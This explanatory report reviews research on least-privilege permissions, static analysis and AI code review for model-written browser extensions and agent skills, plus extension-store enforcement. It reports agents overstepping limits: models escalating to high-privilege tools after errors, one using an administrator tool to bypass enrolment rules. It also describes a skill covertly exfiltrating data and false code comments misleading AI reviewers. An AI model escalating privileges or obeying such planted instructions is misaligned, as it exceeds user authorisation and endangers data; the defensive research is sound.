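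The researchers made each low-privilege tool fail the first time a model called it, with a temporary error such as "service unavailable", and work on the next call. The high-privilege tools always worked. A model had up to five turns, and they counted a task as over-privileged if the model used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%, and the breakdown of Claude's results implies a rate of about 2.6%.

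Errors greatly increased the use of high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 started with one in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. In the enrolment task, the much smaller Qwen3-4B tried the ordinary advising tool first and was told to retry. Instead, it used an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules, then told the user that it had completed the enrolment "via administrative override".

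The models' instructions allowed them to retry or try other tools after a failure, and didn't cover privileges. Some of the switching was therefore a reasonable response to having six equivalent tools and seeing one fail. But ordinary users don't mention privileges either, so models may switch tools in the same way for them.

Yang and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Safety training.** They used an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It made two small models refuse far more often but hardly helped with privileges. The over-privilege rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other.
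- **Instructions.** They told models to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered the rates, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.
- **Training on privileges.** They trained three small models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised them for moving up too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests.

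The training tasks had the same structure as the test, including low-privilege tools that failed once and then worked. The models may have learned mainly to retry, which would help less when they have to choose a level of access without first hitting an error.

This experiment tests which tool an agent uses for one action. Like ChromeSecBench, it doesn't measure the manifests that models write, so the results are a reason to check a model's manifest, but they don't show how often it will be too broad.

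Models could also choose worse when writing manifests than in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who deliberately excluded errors such as "permission denied" so that a model never had a good reason to seek more access. A coding agent testing the summariser could well meet that error, for instance by trying to read a tab before the user has clicked. Requesting access to all sites would remove the error, but so would running the code after the click. A direct test would have models write both the code and the manifest, then check whether the extension still worked with less access.

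### Working out the smallest set of permissions

A program can do part of that check. Let *G* be the set of permissions that the manifest requests and *R* the set that the code needs. Suppose the model's manifest for the summariser requests "scripting", "tabs", "cookies" and all sites. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the privileged calls in the code. The summariser inserts a script into the current tab and sends the text to the summarising service.
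2. Map each call to the permission it needs. Inserting the script needs "scripting" and access to the page. Sending the text may need a host permission for the service's address, depending on how the service is set up.
3. Take the union of these permissions, which gives *R*.
4. Subtract *R* from *G*. The remainder includes "tabs" and "cookies", which the developer can delete.

Subtracting in the other direction, *R* minus *G*, finds calls that will fail because the manifest lacks a permission.

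All-sites access is harder to deal with. Either "activeTab" or "<all_urls>" would give the summariser access to the page, so the call in step 2 doesn't map to a single permission. To choose the narrower one, the analysis has to show that the script runs only after a click. A simple scanner that looks up each function in a list would leave "<all_urls>" in place.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, automated the four steps for cloud software with a tool called PrivLess. They studied 789 applications made of small functions that run on Amazon's cloud, AWS. PrivLess starts at each function's entry point and follows the code to find its calls to Amazon's services. It then looks up the permissions those calls need in a database built from Amazon's documentation and programming libraries. The lookup considers each call's details because, for example, reading an old version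 of a file needs a different permission from reading the current one.

Before the subtraction, PrivLess removes any permission from *R* that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application already works. It also adds back some granted permissions that the code may need indirectly, if the function already uses the same service in a similar way.

The paper found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The paper's headline figure, that developers could remove 99.65% of all permissions, mostly reflects the 184 applications that used wildcards, which grant every action in a service. In the other 605, developers could remove about 62%.

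In one application, the excess arose because the developer gave five functions the same six permissions. The functions managed a list of tasks, and each needed only one permission, such as reading the list or deleting an entry. An attacker who took over the function that displays the list could therefore also delete everything on it. A Chrome extension has a similar weakness, because every part of its background script shares the permissions in the manifest.

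Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested whether the reduced permissions broke anything by running functions from their case-study applications with both the old and new sets. In a simulated version of AWS, 29 of 31 functions behaved the same way with both, although six of the 29 failed both times. On AWS itself the figure was 21 of 31, mainly because one application would not deploy properly there. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute one failure to PrivLess, which had missed a call that went through another company's code. The tool also misses requests that a program sends directly to a web address without using Amazon's library.

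### Access that the code uses but the task does not need

A more basic limit is that the subtraction compares permissions only with the code, so it treats whatever the code does as legitimate. If the model adds a line to the summariser that reads the user's cookies and sends them along with the page text, "cookies" moves into *R*, and the analysis counts it as a needed permission. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues give the example of an extension that changes a page's background colour and also shares the browsing history. That extension would pass their test because it uses every permission it has.

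To catch this, a check must take into account what the user wanted. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for agent skills. One of its examples is a skill called "deep-work", which tracks and charts periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill's instructions also call for the agent to collect network settings and command history and to send the report to a recipient on Telegram.

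SkillScope treats an action as over-privileged for a request if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the task can be completed without it. Sending a report to an outside address is therefore fine when the user asks to share it, but over-privileged when they ask for a local summary.

The tool first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, and picks out those that seem to go beyond the skill's stated purpose. It then writes realistic user requests that would trigger each suspicious action. For each request, it runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once as written and once with the suspicious action removed. An AI judge decides whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

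SkillScope confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. The plain-language instructions caused at least part of the problem in 5,541 of the 6,590 skills, and the code did in 1,498, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of these cases.

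Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues used a simple version of the removal test on a few browser themes that had requested permissions, even though themes only change Chrome's appearance. One had asked for access to bookmarks, tabs and all sites. The researchers deleted the permissions, and the themes still worked. The owner of the all-sites summariser can run a similar test by replacing "<all_urls>" with "activeTab", reloading the extension and pressing the button. If the summary appears, the button didn't need access to all sites, though a feature the owner forgot to try may have stopped working.

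Removing an action tests whether this particular program needs it, but the task might be possible without it. For example, a summariser might use the login cookie to download a second copy of the page and summarise that, when it could have read the text in the open tab. Without the cookie it produces no summary, so the cookie looks necessary. SkillScope's authorisation check might still flag the cookie's use, depending on how broadly "summarise this page" is interpreted by the AI judge. To recognise that the cookie is unnecessary, a reviewer would have to know that the program could have done the job another way.

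SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an over-privileged action runs only when the user's request calls for it. In tests, this reduced how often such actions ran by 88.56%, and legitimate tasks still worked. But the new condition is a sentence in the skill's instructions, which the agent's model has to interpret and follow. The condition does not block the action from outside, as a sandbox would.

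### Permissions for one task at a time

A manifest has to cover everything that an extension may ever do, but an agent's permissions can change with each task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent that a user asks to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The task needs two read-only tools. With a common type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every project that the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but not if the user then asks the agent to fix a bug in the code.

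In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether software could choose permissions from the wording of each task. Each of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments was labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model learned from 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions, and Noyan tested it on the other 100.

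Noyan weighted each permission from one to three by how dangerous it was, then measured how much each method reduced the total weight compared with granting every permission. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced it by 27.9%. Adding the predictions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

The score also rises when the system removes permissions that a task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The small model's predictions left about a fifth of the tasks without at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tested for comparison, did this to only 11% of tasks but gave unnecessary permissions to 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Neither model met the standard Noyan set in advance, which included leaving fewer than 10% of tasks without a necessary permission. An attacker who can alter a task's description may also get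 the system to grant unnecessary permissions.

When an agent lacks a permission, someone has to decide whether to grant it, which means a return to prompts that users tend to approve without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving agents a budget instead. An agent would start with few permissions and pay for more from an allowance that refills over time. Dangerous permissions would cost more, and each permission would expire after a set period. The agent would keep paying for unused permissions until it gave them up. It would see the prices while planning, so it could choose the cheaper way to do a task. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested the idea, and they note that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

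Under the proposal, the system also refuses any request that would give an agent all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things, however much budget remains. With all three, a malicious instruction in the input could direct the agent to leak the data. Once an agent has one of the three, further permissions use 1.5 times the normal amount of budget, and once it has two, they use three times the normal amount.

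An agent doing the page summariser's job would reach this limit whenever someone used it on a private email, because the email's text comes from a stranger, the mailbox is sensitive, and the summarising service is outside the machine. Replacing "<all_urls>" with "activeTab" makes this combination less common, but the user can still cause it with one click.

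## Auditing the code with static analysis, model reviewers and people

Narrow permissions limit the damage a flaw can do, but someone still has to find the flaw. An analysis program can trace how data moves through the code, and an AI model or a person can read the code. A program can even prove a few safety properties of the code.

### Following untrusted data through an extension

Taint analysis is a form of static analysis that marks data from untrusted sources as "tainted" and tracks where it goes. CoCo, the tool that checked the model-written extensions in ChromeSecBench, works this way. Suppose the currency extension contains these two scripts:

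```
// Content script, inside the shop's page
window.addEventListener("message", (event) => {
  if (event.data.url) {
    chrome.runtime.sendMessage(event.data, (rate) => {
      window.postMessage({ rate }, "*");
    });
  }
});

// Background script
chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener((message, sender, reply) => {
  const address = message.url;
  fetch(address).then(r => r.text()).then(reply);
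  return true;
});
```

The analysis has four steps:

1. Mark the untrusted inputs. Any script in the shop's page can post a message, so "event.data" is tainted.
2. Follow the taint through the code. The content script passes "event.data" to "sendMessage".
3. Connect the scripts. Whatever goes into "sendMessage" comes out in the background script as "message", so "message", "message.url" and "address" are all tainted too.
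4. Look for privileged calls that receive tainted data. The call to "fetch" does, so the tool reports the whole path from the page to "fetch".

If the background script used a fixed address for the exchange-rate service, the path would end before "fetch" and there would be nothing to report.

A second search runs the other way, from private data to the outside. Here it would find that the text returned by "fetch" goes back to the page, so the page could read the user's mail. The patent-office cookie leak is a flaw of this type. *DoubleX* (Fass, Somé and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier analyser for extensions that searches in both directions.

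Step 2 is hard in JavaScript because a program can decide while running which function to call, for example by looking it up in a list. CoCo handles this with abstract interpretation, which means working through the program with stand-ins such as "some text from outside" instead of real values. When a stand-in could send the program down either of two branches, the tool has to consider both, so the number of possible paths grows quickly. According to the abstract of *CoCo* (2023), the tool follows branches, messages and scripts in parallel and prioritizes code it has not yet covered. It found at least 43 previously unknown, exploitable vulnerabilities that other leading tools could not detect.

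Better tracking also reduces the work for people. Fass and colleagues ran DoubleX on 154,484 Chrome extensions, and it flagged 278. They confirmed that an attacker could influence 89% of the reported data flows and showed that 184 of the flagged extensions were exploitable. An older tool with a simpler analysis had flagged about 3,300 of 66,000 extensions, and 95% of those were false alarms.

These tools look for mistakes in non-malicious extensions. If the page summariser sends the user's browsing history to its own developer, this kind of search isn't designed to report it, because no message from an outsider is involved.

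### How much the analysis misses

Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that the tool reports. Liu and colleagues cite a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 99.2% for CoCo from earlier research. To check CoCo on their own data, they audited 100 extensions it had flagged and 100 it had not. They found no false alarms and two missed flaws, and reported a recall of 98%.

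That figure comes from dividing the 100 flaws that CoCo caught by the 102 in the sample. Half the extensions in the sample were flagged, but CoCo flagged only about 11% of all extensions, so unflagged extensions and the flaws in them are much more common than the sample suggests.

To correct for this, apply the sample's rates to the full set. CoCo analysed about 14,620 extensions and flagged 1,641, which leaves about 12,980 unflagged. If 2% of those have a flaw, CoCo missed about 260. The recall is then

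1,641 / (1,641 + 260) = 86%.

Two misses are too few to fix the rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for two in 100 runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, which gives a wide range for recall:

| | Lower limit | As observed | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share of unflagged extensions | 0.24% | 2% | 7.0% |
| Extensions with a missed flaw | 31 | 260 | 910 |
| Recall | 98% | 86% | 64% |
| Flawed share of all extensions | 11% | 13% | 17% |

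The reported 98% is thus at the optimistic end of what the sample supports. The correction raises the estimated share of flawed extensions from 11% to about 13%, which does not change the study's main conclusions. A clean result from CoCo still lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 13% to 2%. To narrow the range, the researchers would have to audit many more unflagged extensions, since auditing another hundred flagged ones would add little.

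One of the two misses occurred because CoCo's list of privileged calls lacked a rule for "XMLHttpRequest.open", an older way of making web requests. The tool could therefore miss the same flaw in any extension that uses that call. The other miss involved a complicated path with indirect calls.

### AI models as reviewers

A language model can read unfamiliar code and look for kinds of mistakes that nobody has written a rule for. By 2026, models were finding serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software.

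In October 2026, PHP, the programming language behind most websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. A team at Wiz, a Google company, found both flaws weeks later using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the same OpenAI model. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools. But it said that its knowledge of PHP's history was more important than the model, and that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts.

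Finds like these prove that models can catch flaws that human reviewers overlooked, but they don't show how many flaws the models missed or how many false reports people had to discard. To measure those, researchers need code whose flaws they already know.

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the website-building software. Each plugin had one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without an account. The researchers gave the models the full source code and told them not to browse the internet, because some had looked up the published vulnerability reports in early trials. They tried five prompts, from a bare "Find vuln." to a detailed procedure, and ran each combination three times.

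| Model | Reports that found the known flaw | Cases with the same outcome in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% |

Semgrep, a widely used static analysis tool, found none of the four flaws with its free rules. Models generally did better when the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for, while a longer, more elaborate prompt made little difference. A user could therefore ask about one type of flaw at a time and repeat each question, because one run often missed a flaw that another found.

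The six models missed one plugin's flaw in all 90 attempts, which accounts for much of the failure. On the other three plugins, Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 38 of 45 reports, or 84%. Four plugins are too few to give a reliable rate for any model. All six models have successors, which may well do better.

The researchers also did not measure a false-alarm rate, because the models produced more than 1,600 findings, too many to check. They looked only for the four known flaws. A person who asks a model to review an extension would have the same problem with a long list of findings, and less expertise to sort through it.

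In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms by testing six leading models on 150 single functions, about half of them vulnerable. Each model wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the sound functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the vulnerable ones but also flagged 43% of the sound ones. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because they were promoting their own security model, which had the lowest false-alarm rate at 9.7%.

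A false-alarm rate of 43% would be hard to work with in practice, because most functions in a program are sound. An extension with 20 sound functions would produce eight or nine false alarms. A real review would probably produce fewer, since a model given the whole program can check where a function's input comes from, which it can't do when judging functions one at a time.

### Using one reviewer to filter another

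Static analysis tools also raise false alarms, and developers increasingly use models to filter them out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an earlier tool that gave a model each warning and the relevant code. In a hand-checked sample from eight real C and C++ projects, the tool removed over 85% of the false alarms.

But the sample contained no confirmed flaws, so it could not show whether the tool would also discard real ones. A filter that dismissed every warning would have scored 100%. As with CoCo's recall, the number of flaws remaining among the cases the tool cleared is unknown.

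There is some reason to worry about that number. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models respond when a static analysis tool gives them false information. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Some of the notes with the code falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely stated that the repaired function still lacked one.

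When a note raised a false alarm, the models usually found the check and disputed the note. They were much more likely to accept false assurances, which reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The effect varied by model, and the models reviewed each function in isolation.

Instructions in the prompt did not reliably help, and the best of them failed in a repeat test on new data. For one model, checking each note against the code in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were wrong worked better, raising accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance.

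Model-written code often comes with assurances that it is safe, such as a comment that the input has already been validated or a closing message that the program is secure. Liu and Gao cite a study in which false safety claims in comments helped vulnerable code get past model reviewers. Hiding the comments from the reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them. They also cite a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the size of the risk is unclear. Removing comments before a security review takes little effort, but it can hide an accurate explanation of the code's purpose.

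### Whether a model can review its own work

The best evidence that self-review is useful comes from Sun and colleagues, who asked models to review their own code and measured a detection rate of about 70%. All of that code was vulnerable, so the figure doesn't show how often the models would have flagged sound code.

Asking a model to reconsider its verdict seems to help less. In a small pilot, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat audit 30 pairs of functions, and it judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs. With notes from the analysis tool, it did so in 11. When the researchers then asked it to revisit its verdicts in light of its concerns, the number fell to nine. It changed seven verdicts, five of them from a correct clearance to a false alarm.

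According to Liu and Gao's summary, earlier research also found that models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that self-correction works best when that feedback is reliable. For an extension, the feedback could be a path that CoCo reports, or a test in which a second extension requests the login cookie. Either gives the model something specific to fix, unlike the question "Are you sure this is secure?", which adds no new information.

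A model reviewing its own code may overlook a flaw for the same reason that it wrote the flaw. Some evidence suggests that different models share blind spots too. In ChromeSecBench, all nine models wrote flawed extensions for certain requests. Among the WordPress plugins, the flaw that no model found was in code that made a visitor's input safe and then altered it in a way that undid the protection. According to their reasoning logs, the models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded that an attack was impossible.

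The flaw in that case is exploitable only if the site's administrator turns on a setting that is off by default, so the models may instead have treated the code as inactive and skipped it.

Models don't share every weakness. GPT-4o wrote flawed code in three of 12 attempts at a bookmark manager, while the other eight models never did. A second model can therefore catch some mistakes that the first one tends to make. These results don't directly show whether models are worse at reviewing their own code than another model's. Researchers could test this by having several models write the same programs and then review all of them, including their own. If a model missed more flaws in its own programs than the other reviewers did, that would support using a different model as the reviewer.

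### Alarms without context

Agent skills are a good test of reviewers that look for malicious code, because marketplaces scan them automatically and the scanners disagree widely. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, collected 238,180 unique skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. Between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills failed the scans, depending on the scanner and the marketplace.

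Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from one marketplace. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged just 33. Rejecting every skill that any scanner flagged would exclude 31% of the 27,111, while rejecting only those that all five flagged would exclude 0.1%.

Much of the disagreement may come from scanning skills without the projects they belong to. A skill that reads an access key and contacts a remote server looks like theft on its own, but is normal in a project that publishes websites to that server. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took skills that both a Cisco scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as risky, and examined the repository, or project folder, each came from. A model judged whether the skill's purpose matched the project's code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked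 malicious.

Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) were in repositories that looked suspicious and were not security tools. The researchers conclude that most of the alarms were false.

The 0.52% comes from a sample of skills that had already failed two scans, so it is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious overall. It also excludes ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest failure rates, because ClawHub hosts skills itself and so has no repositories to compare them with.

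More importantly, the method assumes that a skill is probably harmless if it sits in a respectable project that matches it. An attacker can write matching documentation or take over a good project. The researchers found 121 skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names anyone could claim. To limit costs, they gave the model at most three files from each repository and only 100 lines of each file.

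For validation, two people reviewed 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign. With a sample that small, the true share of malicious repositories could still be as high as 18.5%. The reviewers agreed on project maturity in only five of the 18 cases, so human judgement is not a reliable standard for the more subjective parts of the score.

Missing context is also a problem in reports about ordinary software. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes reports that a software maintainer received about flaws that matter only if something else has already gone wrong. In one, an attacker could use a forged cookie to run code on the server, but only after obtaining the secret key that protects cookies. Another demonstrated a crash by calling an internal function directly, bypassing the checks that normally protect it.

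Reviewing the patent-office extension requires the same kind of knowledge. A reviewer that ignores who can send messages to the extension may miss the leak or flag every extension that reads a cookie.

### What people read and what they catch

There are few good figures on how much model-written code people read before running it, and studies of professional programmers are weak evidence about users who can't read JavaScript at all. Part of the appeal of having a model write a tool is that the user doesn't need to understand the code.

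The available evidence suggests people overestimate how secure such code is. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and often rated insecure solutions as secure. Even extension developers often missed the excess permissions that Agarwal and colleagues had planted in manifests, which are much shorter than the code.

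People who use an AI reviewer also face automation bias. Liu and Gao summarise decades of research in which people accept an automated aid's mistakes and overlook what it fails to flag. Explanations from an AI system can increase this reliance, although they reduce it when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task alone. It also helps if people make up their own minds before they see the system's answer, so a reviewer could read the manifest and note anything surprising before seeing a model's review.

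Maintainers of open-source software have to decide which reported flaws are real, and the time this takes may soon delay the repair of those that are. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model were able to confirm its findings before passing them on. Many other people submit AI-written reports without checking them, and several bug bounty programmes have closed or stopped accepting AI-written reports.

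In the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a maintainer describes using an AI agent to assess vulnerability reports and repeatedly challenging its conclusions. The maintainer stops when the agent can write a long explanation for the reporter's AI or, more rarely, shows that the vulnerability is real. The maintainer adopted this higher standard after accepting too many bad reports, and pays closer attention once it is clear that a person is involved. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but a real flaw could get less attention because an AI agent reported it.

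The owner of a personal tool can contribute most to a review by knowing what the tool is for. The owner of the currency extension may not be able to follow the code, but can ask for a list of every site it contacts and every kind of data it reads, and would recognise that a price converter doesn't need access to webmail. The list should come from an analysis tool or from watching the extension run, because the model that wrote the code could repeat its own mistakes in the list.

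### Machine-checked proofs and the eBPF verifier

A machine-checked proof covers every case, including those a careful reviewer could miss, but only for the exact property it proves. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must always or never do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A program called a proof checker verifies every step, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. This makes the method attractive for code and proofs written by a model.

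One possible specification for the currency extension is that the background script contacts only the exchange-rate service, whatever message it receives. The version that fetches "message.url" can't be proved to meet this specification, because a message could contain the address of the user's bank. If the script used a fixed address instead, the proof would be short.

A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so it can miss flaws that the specification doesn't rule out. If the specification for the patent-office extension requires only that the reply correctly state whether the user is logged in, a version that gives the correct answer but also leaks the cookie meets it. A specification that bans cookies from replies to outsiders would expose the leak, but whoever writes it has to know that outsiders can query the extension. If a model writes the specification too, the user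 has less to read but still has to notice what is missing. The proof also assumes that the browser behaves as documented.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, automatically runs a narrower check. Its eBPF feature lets people load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. A mistake in one of these programs could crash the whole machine or expose its memory, so a component called the verifier examines each program before it runs.

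The verifier traces the possible paths through the program and tracks what each value could be. Suppose a program reads a number from a network packet and uses it to pick an entry from a 16-entry table. The number could be anything, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a check that the number is between 0 and 15, the verifier can confirm that the access stays inside the table, and it accepts the program. The verifier also requires that the program finish and never read memory before writing to it.

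CoCo reports an extension when it finds a dangerous path, while the eBPF verifier rejects a program unless it can rule out every dangerous path of the kinds it checks for. The verifier therefore also rejects some safe programs that are too complex for it to analyse, and programmers sometimes have to rewrite correct code so that it passes. This approach is practical because eBPF programs are small and restricted. An ordinary extension would be much harder to check this way because it is written in JavaScript and can build function calls as it runs.

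The verifier does not check what a program is for. Security researchers have written eBPF programs that hide running processes or capture passwords, and these load because they use only the memory and functions the kernel allows. The verifier can also be wrong. In 2021, researchers disclosed an error in how it tracked the possible results of certain arithmetic, which let an ordinary user load a program that took over the machine. Most Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, so a program needs a privileged user's approval and must also pass the verifier.

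## What extension and app stores check, and what gets past them

Store reviewers have an advantage over anyone auditing a single program because they can compare each submission with everything they have already removed. Research on the Chrome and Edge stores suggests that they don't do this enough. Some stores also have far more to review than they used to, because people who can't program can now have a model write an extension and submit it the same day.

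### What Google checks

According to Google's guidance for Chrome developers, automated systems and human reviewers check both new extensions and updates. The review can take longer if an extension requests powerful permissions, such as access to all sites, or if its code is long or hard to read. The all-sites version of the page summariser would therefore probably get a closer look than the "activeTab" version.

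*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) summarises the Chrome Web Store's rules. Google bans malicious extensions, near-duplicates, extensions that do almost nothing, disguised code and hidden functions. It tells developers to request as few permissions as possible, and is supposed to close the accounts of publishers who repeatedly break the rules. Google can also remove extensions from the store, and since version 117 Chrome has disabled known malware on users' machines.

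An extension that can steal passwords can still pass this review. In 2023, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted a test extension that posed as an AI assistant and could read passwords from web pages, and Google accepted it. An assistant that helps with any page has a reason to read every page, so its permissions would not have looked odd. This was a single test, so it doesn't show how often such extensions get through.

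### Copies of extensions that Google had removed

To measure how well Google learns from its own decisions about items in the store, Moreno and colleagues visited the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024. They collected 366,617 extensions and themes, along with the labels Google attaches to removed items, which indicate whether Google took an item down and why.

Their software recorded each extension's manifest settings and calls to browser functions, partly by reading the code and partly by running it in a simulated browser. It converted these records into lists of numbers, so that extensions with similar behaviour had similar numbers. The researchers counted a published extension as potentially infringing if it closely matched one that Google had taken down.

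Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 infringing extensions, about a tenth of the collected items that were still in the store. Of the infringing extensions, 86% were identical or extremely similar to items that Google had previously taken down. Publishers with an earlier takedown were responsible for 11% of the infringing extensions, which suggests that Google wasn't consistently suspending accounts.

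The method finds extensions by their resemblance to removed ones, so it would miss a new kind of malware, and the 86% is not the share of all bad extensions that are copies. "Infringing" also includes many extensions that are merely junk. In the largest groups of similar extensions, 83% of the items replaced the browser's new-tab page, and Google labeled such extensions inconsistently. The researchers confirmed policy violations by hand in 180 cases and reported them to Google. These included 23 empty extensions published from corporate Google accounts, and all 23 disappeared from the store soon afterwards.

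Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. Antivirus scanners had flagged only about 1% of them, but VirusTotal had no record of 95%, so the low figure mostly reflects that nobody had submitted them for scanning.

### How long dangerous extensions stay and how many users they reach

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used daily copies of the store archived since July 2020. They counted 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware by May 2023 and 15,404 removed for breaking other rules. They added the 184 vulnerable extensions that Fass and colleagues had found with DoubleX.

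Together, these extensions had 346 million users over about three years: 280 million for malware, 63 million for policy violations and 3 million for vulnerable extensions. The store's user figures count active copies of Chrome, so a person with two computers, or with two of these extensions, could be counted twice. However, the malware figure covers only extensions that Google eventually caught.

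Hsu and colleagues found that dangerous extensions often stayed in the store for years. Moreno and colleagues found that Google took months or years to remove an infringing version after it was published.

The vulnerable extensions are the most relevant to model-written code because their flaws, like the currency extension's, involve messages from web pages. Half were still in the store and still vulnerable two years after the researchers disclosed the problems. Google's rules mainly cover malice, deception and quality. An honest extension with a serious flaw can comply with all of them, so a developer who submits model-written code shouldn't treat approval as a security audit.

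Users also cannot count on a later fix. Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of extensions in the store had never received an update and about a third used outside code libraries with known vulnerabilities.

### Malware that survived in a second store

Many developers publish the same extension for Chrome and for Microsoft's Edge, which can run nearly identical code. If Google removes one version for malware, Microsoft has good reason to examine the other. In *Two Heads are Better Than One* (February 2026), Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass checked whether malware that Google had removed was also gone from Edge's store.

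Researchers started with 6,000 matched pairs of Chrome and Edge extensions. In 79 of them, Google had at some point removed the Chrome version for malware. The researchers compared the code of the two versions in each pair, then installed and examined by hand the Edge versions that closely resembled the Chrome malware and had never been removed. They confirmed that 13 of these Edge extensions were malicious.

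| Malicious extensions on Edge | Number | Users | Average time on Edge after Chrome's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed | 13 | 150,500 | 480 days |
| Still available in March 2025 | 11 | almost 134,000 | 551 days |
| Never detected by Edge's own checks | 8 | 96,577 | 638 days |

One extension, a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users", collected the browser's cookies every two days, picked out those for Facebook and sent them to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version in August 2024. The Edge version received two updates shortly afterwards and kept stealing cookies for more than a year.

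By December 2025, an update had removed the malicious code from one of the eight undetected extensions. The researchers reported the other seven to Microsoft, which confirmed that five were malicious and removed them within a day. Microsoft's reviewers could evidently recognise the malware once it was reported, so the delay came from not checking these extensions earlier. With a list of Google's malware removals, they would have known which extensions to check.

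The 13 are a minimum because the matching relies on names and descriptions, which malicious developers change more often than others do. Among Chrome extensions that Google labelled as malware, 20% had changed their developer's name, compared with 11% of all extensions.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well stores enforce their rules. Edge and Firefox do not publish reasons for removals. Chrome does, but Chaudhry and colleagues found a reason for only 28% of 216,299 removed extensions, while Moreno and colleagues counted 79% of removals as takedowns by Google. Moreno's count includes a label for minor violations that is missing from Chaudhry's list, which may explain part of the gap.

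Google also reverses some of its decisions. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had at some point returned to the store and at some point been removed for malware. In some cases the developer may have fixed the problem. But Google removed and reinstated one extension several times between 2022 and 2024 while its version number stayed the same, and did not label it as malware until March 2025.

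### Search hijackers with almost no code

In October 2026, Tuckner (2026), in *Searchjacked*, identified 319 Chrome extensions that redirected people's searches for profit. They had an estimated 13.4 million installs over a decade, according to Arntz (2026), in *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*. The scheme worked as follows:

1. An ad offered help with an immediate task, such as finding a manual or converting a PDF.
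2. The ad led to a page that encouraged the user to install an extension from Google's official store. Most of the listings were reachable only by direct link, so people searching the store would not come across them.
3. The extension changed the browser's default search engine.
4. Each search then went to the operator's server, which could record it before forwarding the user to Yahoo or Bing.
5. The forwarded search carried a partner code, so the operator earned a referral payment.

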